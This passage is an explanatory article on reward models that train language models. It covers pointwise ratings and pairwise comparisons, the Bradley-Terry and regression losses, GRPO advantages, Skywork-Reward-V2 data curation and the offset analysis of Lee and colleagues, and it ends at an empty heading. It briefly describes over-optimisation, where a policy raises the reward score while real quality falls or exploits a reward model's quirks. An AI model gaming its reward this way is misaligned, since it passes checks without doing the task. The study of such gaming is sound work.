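# Generalist reward models for language models: combining pointwise and pairwise signals

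## What a reward model does, and what pointwise and pairwise mean

A reward model evaluates a language model's answers in place of people, providing a signal for training. Developers need one because the qualities they want in an answer, such as helpfulness and good style, have no formula, and because a training run produces far more answers than people could read. The language model being trained is called the *policy*. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, likens the reward model to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, which is the game or simulator that produces the rewards.

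A *pointwise* judgement assesses one answer at a time ("4 out of 5"), while a *pairwise* judgement compares two answers to the same prompt ("the left one is better"). Researchers have tried to combine them because each provides information that the other lacks.

### The three steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback

Researchers first developed reinforcement learning from human feedback on simulated robots and Atari games, and later used it to train models that summarise text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to train a general assistant, InstructGPT, from OpenAI's GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors.

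1. **Fine-tuning on demonstrations.** Contractors wrote good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. **Training a reward model on human comparisons.** For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. The reward model learned to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher number.
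3. **Optimising the policy against the reward model.** The policy answered about 31,000 further prompts, for which no human labels existed. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm with the name proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the policy to raise the scores.

In the last step the team also subtracted a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the fine-tuned model it started as. The penalty is meant to limit over-optimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls.

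The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The reward model used to train that InstructGPT was far from perfect. In a cross-validation test, similar reward models predicted the choices of contractors who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6%. Two contractors agreed in about 73% of cases, so the choices the models were learning to predict were quite noisy.

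### Scalar and generative reward models

InstructGPT's reward model is a *scalar* reward model, a language model whose output layer, which normally picks the next word, is replaced by a layer that produces a single number. A *generative* reward model writes an assessment, called a *critique*, and a program then extracts a score or verdict from the text. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also counts models as generative if their reward comes from the probabilities they assign to particular words. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a *semi-scalar* class, in which the model writes a critique and a scalar layer then produces the number. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) uses a similar design, in which one model writes out reasoning and a second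 model with a scalar layer reads the reasoning and scores the answers.

A scalar model normally returns the same score every time it reads the same answer, but a generative model can write several different critiques of that answer and produce several scores, which a program can add up or average.

### Label, loss and output

The words "pointwise" and "pairwise" can describe three separate parts of a reward model, and much confusion comes from running them together.

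The *label* is the judgment that a human or a stronger AI supplies. A rating of one answer is a pointwise label, and a preference between two answers is a pairwise label.

The *loss* is the measure of error that training reduces. Here r(x, y) is the model's score for answer y to prompt x. A pointwise loss compares r(x, y) with a target for that answer, for instance by squaring the difference between the score and a human rating. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry loss, which rests on the assumption that each answer has a hidden score and that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their hidden scores.

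The *output* is what the model produces in use, and it can be pointwise or pairwise. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) describes both forms for an ordinary language model acting as judge, which can score one answer from 1 to 10 or pick the better of two. Scores can be sorted directly into a ranking, while pairwise choices need a further step, such as a vote or a tournament, to rank a longer list. Liu and colleagues define "pointwise" by the output rather than the input, so the term covers any model that gives each answer its own score, even if it reads several answers side by side first.

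A single reward model often combines pointwise and pairwise parts. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on pairwise labels with a pairwise loss, but in use it takes one answer and returns one score. The team also collected pointwise labels, by asking contractors to rate every answer from 1 to 7 before ranking the whole set, but it trained the reward model only on the rankings and dropped ties. It is also common to convert pointwise labels into pairs. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pointwise or Pairwise* that pairing is often the designer's choice rather than something the data requires. In one of their examples, researchers built preference pairs from GPT-4's numerical ratings and trained with a version of the Bradley-Terry loss. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected both ratings and preferences for the same answers and trained several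 kinds of model on them, including one that writes a comparison of two answers and ends with a verdict.

| Reward model | Label | Loss | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | ranking of 4 to 9 answers | pairwise | score for one answer |
| Regression model (Wang and colleagues) | rating on a five-point scale | pointwise | score for one answer |
| Model from GPT-4 ratings (example in Lee and colleagues) | numerical rating | pairwise | score for one answer |
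| "Pairwise Justifier" (Wang and colleagues) | preference with written reasons | next-word prediction | verdict on two answers |

The scores of a model with a pairwise loss and a pointwise output have no fixed zero. Adding 10 to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged, so the loss stays the same too. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted their reward model's scores before step three so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. But as Lee and colleagues note, one can also add a different amount for each prompt without changing any preference the model predicts. The pairwise loss therefore does not make scores comparable across prompts, and a 7 on one prompt and a 5 on another do not show that the first answer is better.

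### What ratings and comparisons each leave out

Suppose raters give three answers, A, B and C, the ratings 4, 4 and 2 on a five-point scale, but slightly prefer A when they see A and B together. A model trained only on the ratings gets the same target for A and B, so it isn't trained to separate them. Training only on comparisons teaches a model that A beats B and that both beat C. The scores 4.2, 3.9 and 2 fit those comparisons, but so do 9.2, 9.1 and 9, so the comparisons don't show whether C is a bad answer or the weakest of three excellent ones.

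Both gaps appear in real data. In Wang and colleagues' set, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs whose two answers had equal helpfulness ratings. The team also had to add an option, "Neither response is valid", for pairs so poor that picking a winner was pointless. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found preferences between equally rated answers even more often. The ratings were tied in 40.8% of its 500 human comparisons, and in about two thirds of those ties people chose a winner when they compared the answers directly.

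Bansal and colleagues found that ratings and direct comparisons of the same answers disagree about 60% of the time, for both humans and GPT-3.5. But in the human data, the two methods picked opposite winners in only about 14% of comparisons; in the remaining disagreements, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. Wang and colleagues found much closer agreement between the two kinds of label, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of a preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. This may be partly because their annotators rated both answers and then compared them within a single task, whereas Bansal and colleagues collected ratings and comparisons independently.

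Ratings leave another problem unsolved, because any scalar score assumes that preferences fit on a single scale. *Lecture 8*, from the course that goes with Lambert's textbook, lists reasons to doubt this: people's preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, mix several qualities and can be circular. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce their choices. A model that judges pairs can represent this cycle, but a training procedure that requires one reward per answer will have to contradict at least one of those preferences.

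### The GRPO advantage

How much the missing information matters depends on what the training algorithm does with a reward. PPO compares each reward with a forecast from a separate value model, usually about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which dispenses with the value model. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in that work), the reward model scores all of them, and the group's own average serves as the baseline. For the i-th of G answers, with rewards r₁ to r_G, the *advantage* is

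Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

For the same three answers, rewards of 4, 4 and 2 give advantages of about +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41, so training does not favour A over B. Rewards of 4.2, 3.9 and 2 give +0.86, +0.55 and −1.40, so training favours A over B. Rewards of 9.2, 9.1 and 9 give +1.22, 0 and −1.22, because dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies small gaps. C is now nearly as good as A, yet training lowers its probability almost as much as it would for a bad answer.

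The subtraction also removes any amount shared by the rewards of all answers to a prompt, which is exactly what a pairwise loss leaves undetermined. *DeepSeekMath* notes that GRPO's comparison of answers within a group matches how reward models usually learn, which is from comparisons between answers to the same question. However, the subtraction discards the overall level of quality even when the reward model has it right, so the best of several bad answers earns a positive advantage.

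The rewards don't have to come from a reward model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses the same formula with a reward of 1 when a program verifies that the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

GRPO can also train a generative reward model, which then takes the policy's role. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-GRM this way by having it write several judgements of the same answers. They gave a judgement +1 if it scored the answer with the best label highest, and −1 otherwise. When there was only one answer, the score had to match the label to get +1. GRPO's formula then turned these rewards into advantages.

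### What "generalist" demands

A program that checks answers works very well where it applies. It can compare a mathematical result with the known solution or run code against tests, so no learned judge is necessary. But Liu and colleagues note that such rules cover only part of mathematics and coding, and that elsewhere the criteria are more varied and there is often no reference answer. In InstructGPT's reward-model data, about 57% of prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, which largely falls outside such rules, and roughly 18% asked for classification or question answering. One illustrative prompt asks for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach and befriends a seal. A program could check that the story contains both animals, but little else that matters to a reader.

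For these cases Liu and colleagues want a generalist reward model, and one requirement is that it accept one, two or many answers. A model that only picks winners doesn't meet this requirement because it can't evaluate an answer on its own. *IRPM* (2026) adds that pairwise verdicts must be converted into scores before reinforcement learning can use them. Scoring each answer separately avoids that step, but the ratings usually used to train such scoring cost more to collect at scale than preferences do. Much of the work on combining the two signals starts from this mismatch, in which preferences are cheaper to collect but separate scores are more convenient to use.

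Liu and colleagues also want judgements to improve when the model uses more computation. Their model's average score across benchmarks rose from 67.9 with one sampled judgement to 71.0 when they added up the scores from 32 judgements.

The hardest requirement to meet is accuracy across domains. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, one public scalar model reached 94.1% on one benchmark but stayed below 61% on the other three. More recent models have not closed the gap. *RMGAP* (2026) tested reward models on diverse preferences in four domains. The best scalar model picked the better answer of a pair 69.97% of the time and the best generative model 69.77%, compared with 50% for guessing.

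## Scalar reward models trained on comparisons, ratings or both

Most scalar reward models learn from preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. Others learn from ratings, and several teams have combined both signals, either by changing the pairwise loss or by training one network on both.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

The Bradley-Terry model gives every answer a hidden score s. In the form that the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) uses, the probability that people prefer answer i to answer j is

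P(i preferred to j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(sᵢ) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))). This is the sigmoid function, σ, applied to the difference between the two scores. A reward model supplies the scores, so for a preference pair with chosen answer y_c and rejected answer y_r, it predicts the recorded choice with probability σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)). Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the negative logarithm of that probability:

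loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

Suppose the model scores the chosen answer 2 and the rejected answer 1. The gap is 1 and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that people prefer the chosen answer 73% of the time, and the loss is 0.31. A gap of 3 raises the prediction to 95% and cuts the loss to 0.05. If the rejected answer scores 3 points higher, the prediction is 5% and the loss is 3.05.

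The strength of each correction during training is proportional to 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.05 for a gap of 3, 0.5 for equal scores and 0.95 for a gap of −3. The largest corrections therefore come from pairs that the model orders wrongly by a wide margin. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) states that they come from pairs with similar scores, which is true only among pairs that the model already orders correctly. Some of the wrongly ordered pairs are mistakes by the model and others are labelling errors. The loss treats both the same way, so a wrong label can harm training considerably.

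The 73% prediction stays the same if both scores rise by 10, because the loss depends only on the difference between scores for the same prompt. The best Bradley-Terry model that Wang and colleagues trained gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65 on a standard test, and an answer that scored −15 was as likely to be the chosen one in its pair as the rejected one. *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device".

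The unconstrained offset is mostly harmless for reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues point out that adding a term that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the optimal policy, and GRPO subtracts any such term anyway. The offset is a problem when a developer needs a fixed threshold, for instance to decide which answers are good enough for fine-tuning.

### Regression on ratings

Regression fixes the scale by training the model to predict each answer's rating t, with the loss (r(x, y) − t)². With several attributes, the output layer produces one number for each, and the loss sums the squared errors. Wang and colleagues used five attributes, each rated from 0 to 4: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Predictions mostly stay within that range, and people can look up what they mean. For helpfulness, 4 means perfectly helpful and 3 means mostly helpful. Developers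 can therefore set a threshold and see whether an answer scored badly on correctness or only on verbosity.

Reinforcement learning usually needs one reward, however, so someone has to decide how much each attribute counts. Wang and colleagues searched for the best weights on the benchmark itself, and the five-attribute model still scored slightly lower than a model trained on helpfulness alone. The survey on preference tuning describes another solution, ArmoRM, which first learns several attributes from ratings. A small gating layer then learns how to weigh them from preference pairs, using the Bradley-Terry loss.

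The main difficulty with regression is getting good labels. Ratings are only informative if raters share a standard and apply it consistently over time, whereas a comparison only requires them to judge two answers against each other. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected preferences for this reason in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They knew of work in which scoring answers separately had been more effective, but they used both people and language models as annotators and saw no practical way to hold all the annotators to one scale. Ratings also often tie, which is a further drawback.

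Comparisons are noisy too. In Wang and colleagues' data, the annotators' raw agreement on the direction and strength of a preference was only 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The team kept the three most similar annotations for each pair and dropped pairs where those three were still far apart or the average preference was zero. Agreement rose to 0.88, above the 0.79 for the dataset's helpfulness ratings, but part of the rise is automatic because the procedure removes disagreement.

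### Margins and weights in the pairwise loss

A *margin* is the simplest way to bring rating information into a pairwise loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) − m)

The margin m is how much the chosen answer should win by. It can be the difference between two ratings (ratings of 4 and 2 give m = 2) or a strength of preference that annotators state directly. Wang and colleagues used stated strengths of 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better".

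The margin can penalise correct predictions heavily. If m is 3 and the model gives the chosen answer a lead of 1, the order is right but the loss is 2.13. That is exactly the loss for a pair with m = 1 that the model puts in the wrong order by 1 point. Wang and colleagues therefore tried moving m outside the logarithm:

loss = −m · log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

This *scaled* loss treats a pair with m = 3 as if it appeared three times in the data. The correct prediction with a lead of 1 now has a loss of 0.94. If the model scores the rejected answer higher by 3, the scaled loss is 9.15, compared with 6.00 for the margin loss. Slight preferences get the least weight, which is useful because annotators make more mistakes on them.

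Both versions still depend only on the difference between two scores, so neither gives the scores a fixed zero. They use the size of the gap between two ratings but not the level of the ratings, so ratings of 5 and 3 have the same effect as ratings of 3 and 1.

### Regression first, comparisons afterwards

Training on ratings first and then on comparisons can also preserve the absolute level of the ratings. In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested this combination and each method on its own. They knew of no earlier public dataset that allowed a fair comparison of the methods. Existing datasets had either ratings or preferences collected directly, and converting one into the other loses information.

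The experiments used the HelpSteer2 dataset, which has about 10,000 prompts with two answers each. Three to five annotators per prompt rated the answers and recorded which one they preferred. After filtering, 6,766 preference pairs remained for training. Every model started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The test was RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, in four categories: chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. The overall score is the average accuracy across the categories.

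| Training | RewardBench | Difficult chat |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on five attributes | 92.4 | 85.5 |
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 | 78.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Helpfulness regression, then plain Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 82.9 |
| Helpfulness regression, then Bradley-Terry with margin | 93.0 | 83.8 |
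| Helpfulness regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 | 85.7 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry, then helpfulness regression | 92.2 | 84.9 |

Ratings and comparisons worked about equally well, as long as the pairwise loss made good use of the strength of preference. The best result came from training with regression and then with the scaled loss. The team then extended the change in the network's weights between those two stages by about half, which raised the score to 94.1, the highest of more than 140 models on the public leaderboard at the time.

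A model trained with Bradley-Terry first and regression second scored lower than one trained with regression alone. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the scale of Bradley-Terry scores, which training does not fix. A model whose outputs range from about −35 to 5 makes very large errors at the start of regression, where the targets lie between 0 and 4, so it is a poor starting point.

When the team repeated the best-performing recipe with pairs derived from the ratings instead of the direct preferences, the model scored 92.9, no better than with regression alone. The gain therefore depended on the extra information in the annotators' direct comparisons, not just on adding a second stage with a pairwise loss. Lee and colleagues likewise report mixed results from earlier studies that turned numerical labels into pairs.

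The differences at the top of the table are small. On a test of this size, chance alone can move a score near 93 by about half a point, and for each method the team reported whichever of four saved versions scored highest on RewardBench. A high RewardBench score also didn't predict good results on harder tests. Liu, Zeng and colleagues later ran the finished model on RM-Bench, whose hard pairs contain a better answer and a worse one with a more attractive style. The model picked the better answer in only 47.8% of those pairs, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

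### One network with two outputs

Instead of training on one kind of label after the other, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained on both at once. Their design, SMORM, has a shared language model with two output layers. One layer produces a single preference score, s, and learns from pairs. The other produces a list of attribute scores, a, and learns from ratings. The joint loss is the sum of the two:

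loss = −log σ(s(x, y_c) − s(x, y_r)) + ‖a(x′, y′) − t‖²

Here t is the list of ratings for answer y′ to prompt x′. Both terms train the shared network, but the pairs and the rated answers can come from different datasets, so a developer can combine a small, expensive set of ratings with a large, cheap set of preference pairs.

Joint training improved both the preference output and the rating output of a reward model based on Google's Gemma 2B. With 40,000 preference pairs and 20,000 human-rated answers, the preference output's RewardBench score rose from 64.2 to 71.0 and the rating output's rose from 55.8 to 65.4. With 400,000 pairs and 240,000 answers rated by GPT, the preference output rose from 68.2 to 72.8 and the rating output from 50.6 to 63.6. The rating output gained even more with Mistral 7B and the smaller datasets, rising from 66.0 to 79.9 on RewardBench and from 52.0 to 64.4 on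 RM-Bench.

Zhang and colleagues explain this mathematically. If ratings and preferences generally agree, an answer's average attribute score is at least a fixed multiple of its preference score minus an error term. Training on plentiful pairs therefore also sets a lower bound on the attribute scores. This bound is too low to be useful if the error term is large, and it doesn't guarantee that the two scores rank answers in the same order.

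In the benchmark comparison, each baseline saw only pairs or only ratings while the joint model saw both, so some of the gain may come from the additional labels. A separate experiment provides a better control. Zhang and colleagues trained a preference model on pairs and a rating model on ratings, then used their combined scores to select the best of many answers from a policy. The results were worse than with the preference model alone, which they blame on the weak rating model. The joint model did better than either, which suggests that sharing a network has a benefit that combining two models' scores does not provide.

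That experiment was part of a study of over-optimisation. The study either trained the policy, Gemma 2B, against a reward model with PPO or sampled up to 405 answers per prompt from it and kept the one with the highest reward. A larger reward model stood in for human judgement. When the reward model's training data and the policy's prompts came from the same source, PPO against the plain Bradley-Terry model first improved the policy and then made it worse, even as the reward kept rising. Against the joint model, the policy kept improving. On prompts from a different source, the policy showed no clear decline with a plain Bradley-Terry model built on Mistral 7B, although it still did better with the joint model. The main weakness of this evidence is that no people judged the final answers.

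With a gating layer like ArmoRM's also added, the 7B version scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 88.8 for a 70B regression model trained on the same ratings. The difference is tiny, and the smaller model also had 40,000 preference pairs. An 8B version matched ArmoRM's 90.4 with 20,000 rated answers instead of 585,400, so preferences seem able to replace a large share of the ratings.

Developers can also keep the signals in separate models and use them at different stages. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of chat characters for a live product, uses two models trained on preferences. One scores each answer separately, and the other takes both answers together and predicts the winner. Only the first guides reinforcement learning, but both help measure whether a new version of the policy beats the old one, so a policy that merely exploits quirks of the first model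 is less likely to pass.

### Skywork-Reward-V2 and the quality of preference data

The strongest open scalar models of 2025 used none of these combinations. Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Skywork AI trained the eight Skywork-Reward-V2 models with the plain Bradley-Terry loss and focused on the data. They had compared reward models built on Gemma-2-27B and found that every version with a modified loss did worse on average than the plain one, though they don't extend this claim to other model families.

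The team gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. A first stage of curation, which covered about one million pairs, repeated the following steps eight times:

1. **Human checking.** Annotators judged a set of pairs according to written guidelines. They could use search engines and language models, for instance to run code, but had to make the final decision themselves.
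2. **Finding weak spots.** The team trained a reward model on pairs labelled by language models and tested it on the human-checked pairs.
3. **Retrieving similar pairs.** For each test pair that the reward model got wrong, a program retrieved eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. For pairs it got right, the program retrieved fewer the more confident the model was.
4. **Guided labelling.** Several language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples, and the team combined their verdicts.

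In the second stage, which was automated, the team trained another reward model only on human-checked pairs. They kept a pair from the remaining pool if its label matched the preference of that model and of either the language-model judges or the best reward model from the first stage. After filtering, 26 million pairs remained. In a sample, people agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and with 92% of its label reversals.

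The human work took fewer than 20 annotators about nine months and cost an estimated 10 to 70 cents per pair. In tests on an early version of the data, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs brought almost no improvement. After eight rounds, filtering without human guidance gave an average benchmark score of 74.2, while the full method, which includes that guidance, gave 79.0. The score rose to 83.0 when the team also reversed labels it judged wrong and put those pairs back. Training on about 290,000 curated pairs was enough for an 8B model to outscore the 70B INF-ORM, previously the best open model.

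| Model | Average of seven benchmarks | RM-Bench, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' final model, 70B | 71.6 | 47.8 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | 73.8 | 54.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 70.9 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 1.7B | 75.2 | 59.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 79.3 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 85.8 | 86.5 |
| The same with reversed pairs added | 88.6 | 93.5 |

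The largest change is on the hard pairs, where style favours the worse answer. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) trained a 9B Gemma model on the preference data of the previous Skywork generation. The model chose the better answer in 87.6% of the easy pairs, where style favours that answer, but in only 42.4% of the hard ones, so it was following style much of the time. The new data greatly reduced this reliance on style, although the 8B Qwen3 model still scores well below the Llama model of the same size.

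The models also worked as rewards in training. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with several reward models and tested the resulting policies on four chat benchmarks. The policy trained with the new 8B Llama reward model averaged 52.3, while those trained with two reward models from the previous generation averaged 45.9 and 49.0.

The models look less impressive in outside tests. On *RMGAP*, where the better answer depends on the style the user asks for, the 8B Qwen3 model was the most accurate scalar model, but it picked the best of four answers only 49.16% of the time. The 8B Llama model was about two points behind it, although it ranked above the Qwen3 model in Skywork's own comparison. Liu, Zeng and colleagues warn that a single reward model may favour certain kinds of answer, and that their strict guidelines may have suppressed minority preferences.

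### How scalar models compare with generative ones

A scalar score takes about as much computation as generating one token, while a written comparison can take hundreds of tokens. In Wang and colleagues' matched data, the scalar models were also more accurate. A model trained to write out the annotators' reasons before its verdict scored 88.1 on RewardBench, and one trained to give only the verdict scored 90.0. The team cautions that its set of free-form reasons was small and that other data could change the result.

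Later generative models closed that gap with far less preference data. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 8B model on 20,000 examples to compare two answers either immediately or after written reasoning. It averaged 77.6 on three benchmarks with immediate verdicts and 84.2 with reasoning. Skywork's scalar model, trained from the same base on 26 million pairs, averaged 83.2. Scalar models could still compete with the best, since the Llama-based Skywork model, which Wu and colleagues left out of their comparison, averages 89.7 on the same benchmarks.

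Scalar and generative models also have different weaknesses. Wu and colleagues found that scalar models do better on the easy pairs of RM-Bench and generative models do better on the hard pairs. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) compared a Skywork scalar model with a generative judge that uses a learned list of criteria. The scalar model had the higher average on three benchmarks (90.3 against 87.2) but scored lower at judging whether answers followed precise instructions (64.1 against 81.9).

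Scalar models' rankings change less when a prompt is reworded. *RMGAP* worded each request in three equivalent ways and counted how often a model ranked the four answers the same way all three times. The 8B Qwen3 Skywork model did so in 57.95% of cases. Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model that wrote out its ranking, did so in 16.34%, although its accuracy on pairs was almost the same.

But a scalar score comes without reasons. If a reward model gives a wrong medical answer a high score, users can't tell from the number whether the model missed the error or gave too much weight to a confident tone. Attribute scores narrow this down a little, but they don't identify the faulty sentence. A scalar model also gives the same score on every run, so averaging requires several models, each trained separately. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, combining three scalar models raised the RewardBench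 score from 64.2 to 65.2 with the smaller dataset and from 68.2 to 71.0 with the larger one.

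## When learning from differences beats learning from scores

Developers who have a numerical reward for every answer can train a reward model on the rewards themselves or on the differences between them. Lee and colleagues worked out mathematically when each method does better, then tested both on language-model answers. In their setting, every prompt has several answers with rewards, so both methods start from the same information.

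### Two ways to fit the same rewards

*Value regression*, the pointwise method, applies the squared-error loss used for ratings. It picks the reward function f that minimises the average of (f(x, y) − r)², where r is the recorded reward for answer y to prompt x. *Value difference regression* is the pairwise method. It takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and minimises the average of

((f(x, y₁) − f(x, y₂)) − (r₁ − r₂))²

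Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, this loss uses the size of the gap between two answers' scores, not just which answer won. A program can subtract the prompt's average error from each answer's error and square the results, which gives the same loss up to a constant factor without going through every pair.

Lee and colleagues assume that the true reward is a sum of two parts:

r\*(x, y) = f\*(x, y) + b\*(x)

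The reward model can learn f\*. The offset b\* can be any function of the prompt alone. For instance, a hard maths problem might lower the reward of every answer. The offset doesn't affect which answer is best, but value regression is still trained to fit it.

Suppose an answer either has some good feature or lacks it, and the feature adds 1 to the reward.

| Prompt | Offset | Answers | Rewards |
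|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | without, without, with | 3, 3, 4 |
| Hard | 0 | with, with, without | 1, 1, 0 |

Pointwise least squares with an intercept estimates the feature's effect as the average reward of answers with the feature, (4 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2, minus the average of those without it, (3 + 3 + 0)/3 = 2, which gives 0. Within each prompt, though, an answer with the feature always earns exactly 1 more than an answer without it, so value difference regression gives the correct effect of 1.

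The pointwise method fails here because most answers with the feature belong to the hard prompt. With an offset of 6 on the easy prompt, its estimate would be −1, and the model would score answers without the feature higher. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. A model that could lower its predictions for hard prompts would avoid the error, so the problem arises only to the extent that the model can't represent the offset.

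### Bias and variance

Lee and colleagues first analyse *finite classes*, where training picks the best function from a finite list of candidates. Suppose there are n prompts and N labelled answers in total. Let σ² be the variance of the noise in the rewards, R the largest possible reward and F the largest value that any candidate predicts. The misspecification error ε is the average squared error of the best candidate on the true rewards. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the upper bounds on the error are:

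- value regression: 2ε + (F² + F·R)/n + σ²/N
- value difference regression: F²/n + (σ² + F·R)/N

Both bounds concern errors in the relative rewards of answers to the same prompt. Differencing removes the 2ε term, which doesn't shrink with more data. It also divides F·R by the number of answers instead of the number of prompts, so extra answers per prompt reduce that term.

Lee and colleagues also constructed a case where value regression fails, because a larger upper bound doesn't prove that a method does worse. On a scale up to 8, the good answer gets a reward of 7 and the bad answer 6 on one prompt, while on another they get 1 and 0. The good answer makes up a quarter of the samples on the high-reward prompt and three quarters on the other. Given 100 draws from these two prompts, value regression ranks the bad answer higher on both with a probability above 99.9%. With at least two answers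 per draw, value difference regression almost always ranks them correctly.

Subtracting one answer's score from another's removes only errors that are the same for every answer to a prompt. If raters overrate long answers, for example, the error varies with length and remains in the score difference between a long answer and a short one.

In *linear classes*, where the score is a weighted sum of d fixed features, neither method always wins. If the model can represent the true reward exactly, both bounds have the form

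σ²d/N + R²α²d/N²

again without constants and logarithms. Here α measures how extreme the most unusual answers are compared with typical variation in the data. For value regression, d and α describe the features themselves. For value difference regression, they describe how the features differ between answers to the same prompt. If answers to a prompt rarely differ in a feature that matters, α can be much larger for differencing. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with a feature that 1% of answers have, α is about 2 for value regression and 7 for differencing.

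In the extreme case, all answers to one prompt have the feature and all answers to another lack it. The feature then never varies within a prompt, so differencing can't estimate its effect. Value regression can estimate it by comparing the two prompts, though a difference in their offsets can bias the result. The choice is therefore a bias-variance trade-off, in which value regression risks systematic error from the offsets and differencing risks a noisier estimate because it discards the information in absolute rewards.

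Lee and colleagues compared differencing with value regression in a simulation with 200 prompts and eight answers each. They measured *regret*, the reward lost by choosing the answer with the highest predicted score instead of the best one. They made useful comparisons rare by drawing only 2% of answers from the less common of two groups. Without an offset, value regression had 0.004 less regret than differencing. Differencing had 0.019 less when the offset was half as large as the part of the reward that depends on the answer, and 0.249 less when it was twice as large. Value regression had much less regret (0.839 less without an offset) only when the data contained no useful comparisons. When the data contained some, differencing could reduce regret in this simulation by much more than it could increase it.

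Developers usually don't know how large the offsets are. Lee and colleagues therefore also trained models on weighted mixtures of the two losses and chose the weight whose model best predicted reward differences on held-out prompts. That model performed nearly as well as the better of the two methods, except when the useful comparisons were missing entirely.

### The test on language-model answers

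For a more realistic test, Lee and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts from chat, mathematics, coding and summarisation datasets. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, write 1,000 answers to each prompt. They represented each answer by the average of the model's internal activations, a list of 3,072 numbers, and trained linear scorers on these lists. The rewards came from three existing reward models, ArmoRM and two from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. Each scorer learned from 800 prompts, then picked one of the 1,000 answers to each of the other 200.

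With at least 64 labelled answers per training prompt, value difference regression had significantly lower regret for all three reward models. With 512, it reduced regret by 9.7% for the Llama-based Skywork model, 13.0% for the Qwen3-based one and 24.0% for ArmoRM. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Differencing removes the arbitrary offset that Bradley-Terry training leaves in Skywork's scores for each prompt, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the largest gain was with ArmoRM, which learned its attributes from ratings.

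It is also weak evidence about human labels. HelpSteer2, for instance, has far fewer than 64 human-rated answers per prompt. It is more relevant to developers who distil an existing reward model into one that needs less compute, or who get numerical rewards from automatic checks. Lee and colleagues also trained only a linear layer, and a fully trained network might learn much of the offset from the prompt.

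A smaller experiment used reward models to guide a search for solutions to competition mathematics problems. The pairwise version learned only which of two steps was better. With a linear scorer, it solved 16 of 100 problems, and value regression solved 15. With a small neural network, it solved 13, and value regression solved 10. Each method had only one search run, so these differences could easily be chance.

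### Do people compare more reliably than they rate?

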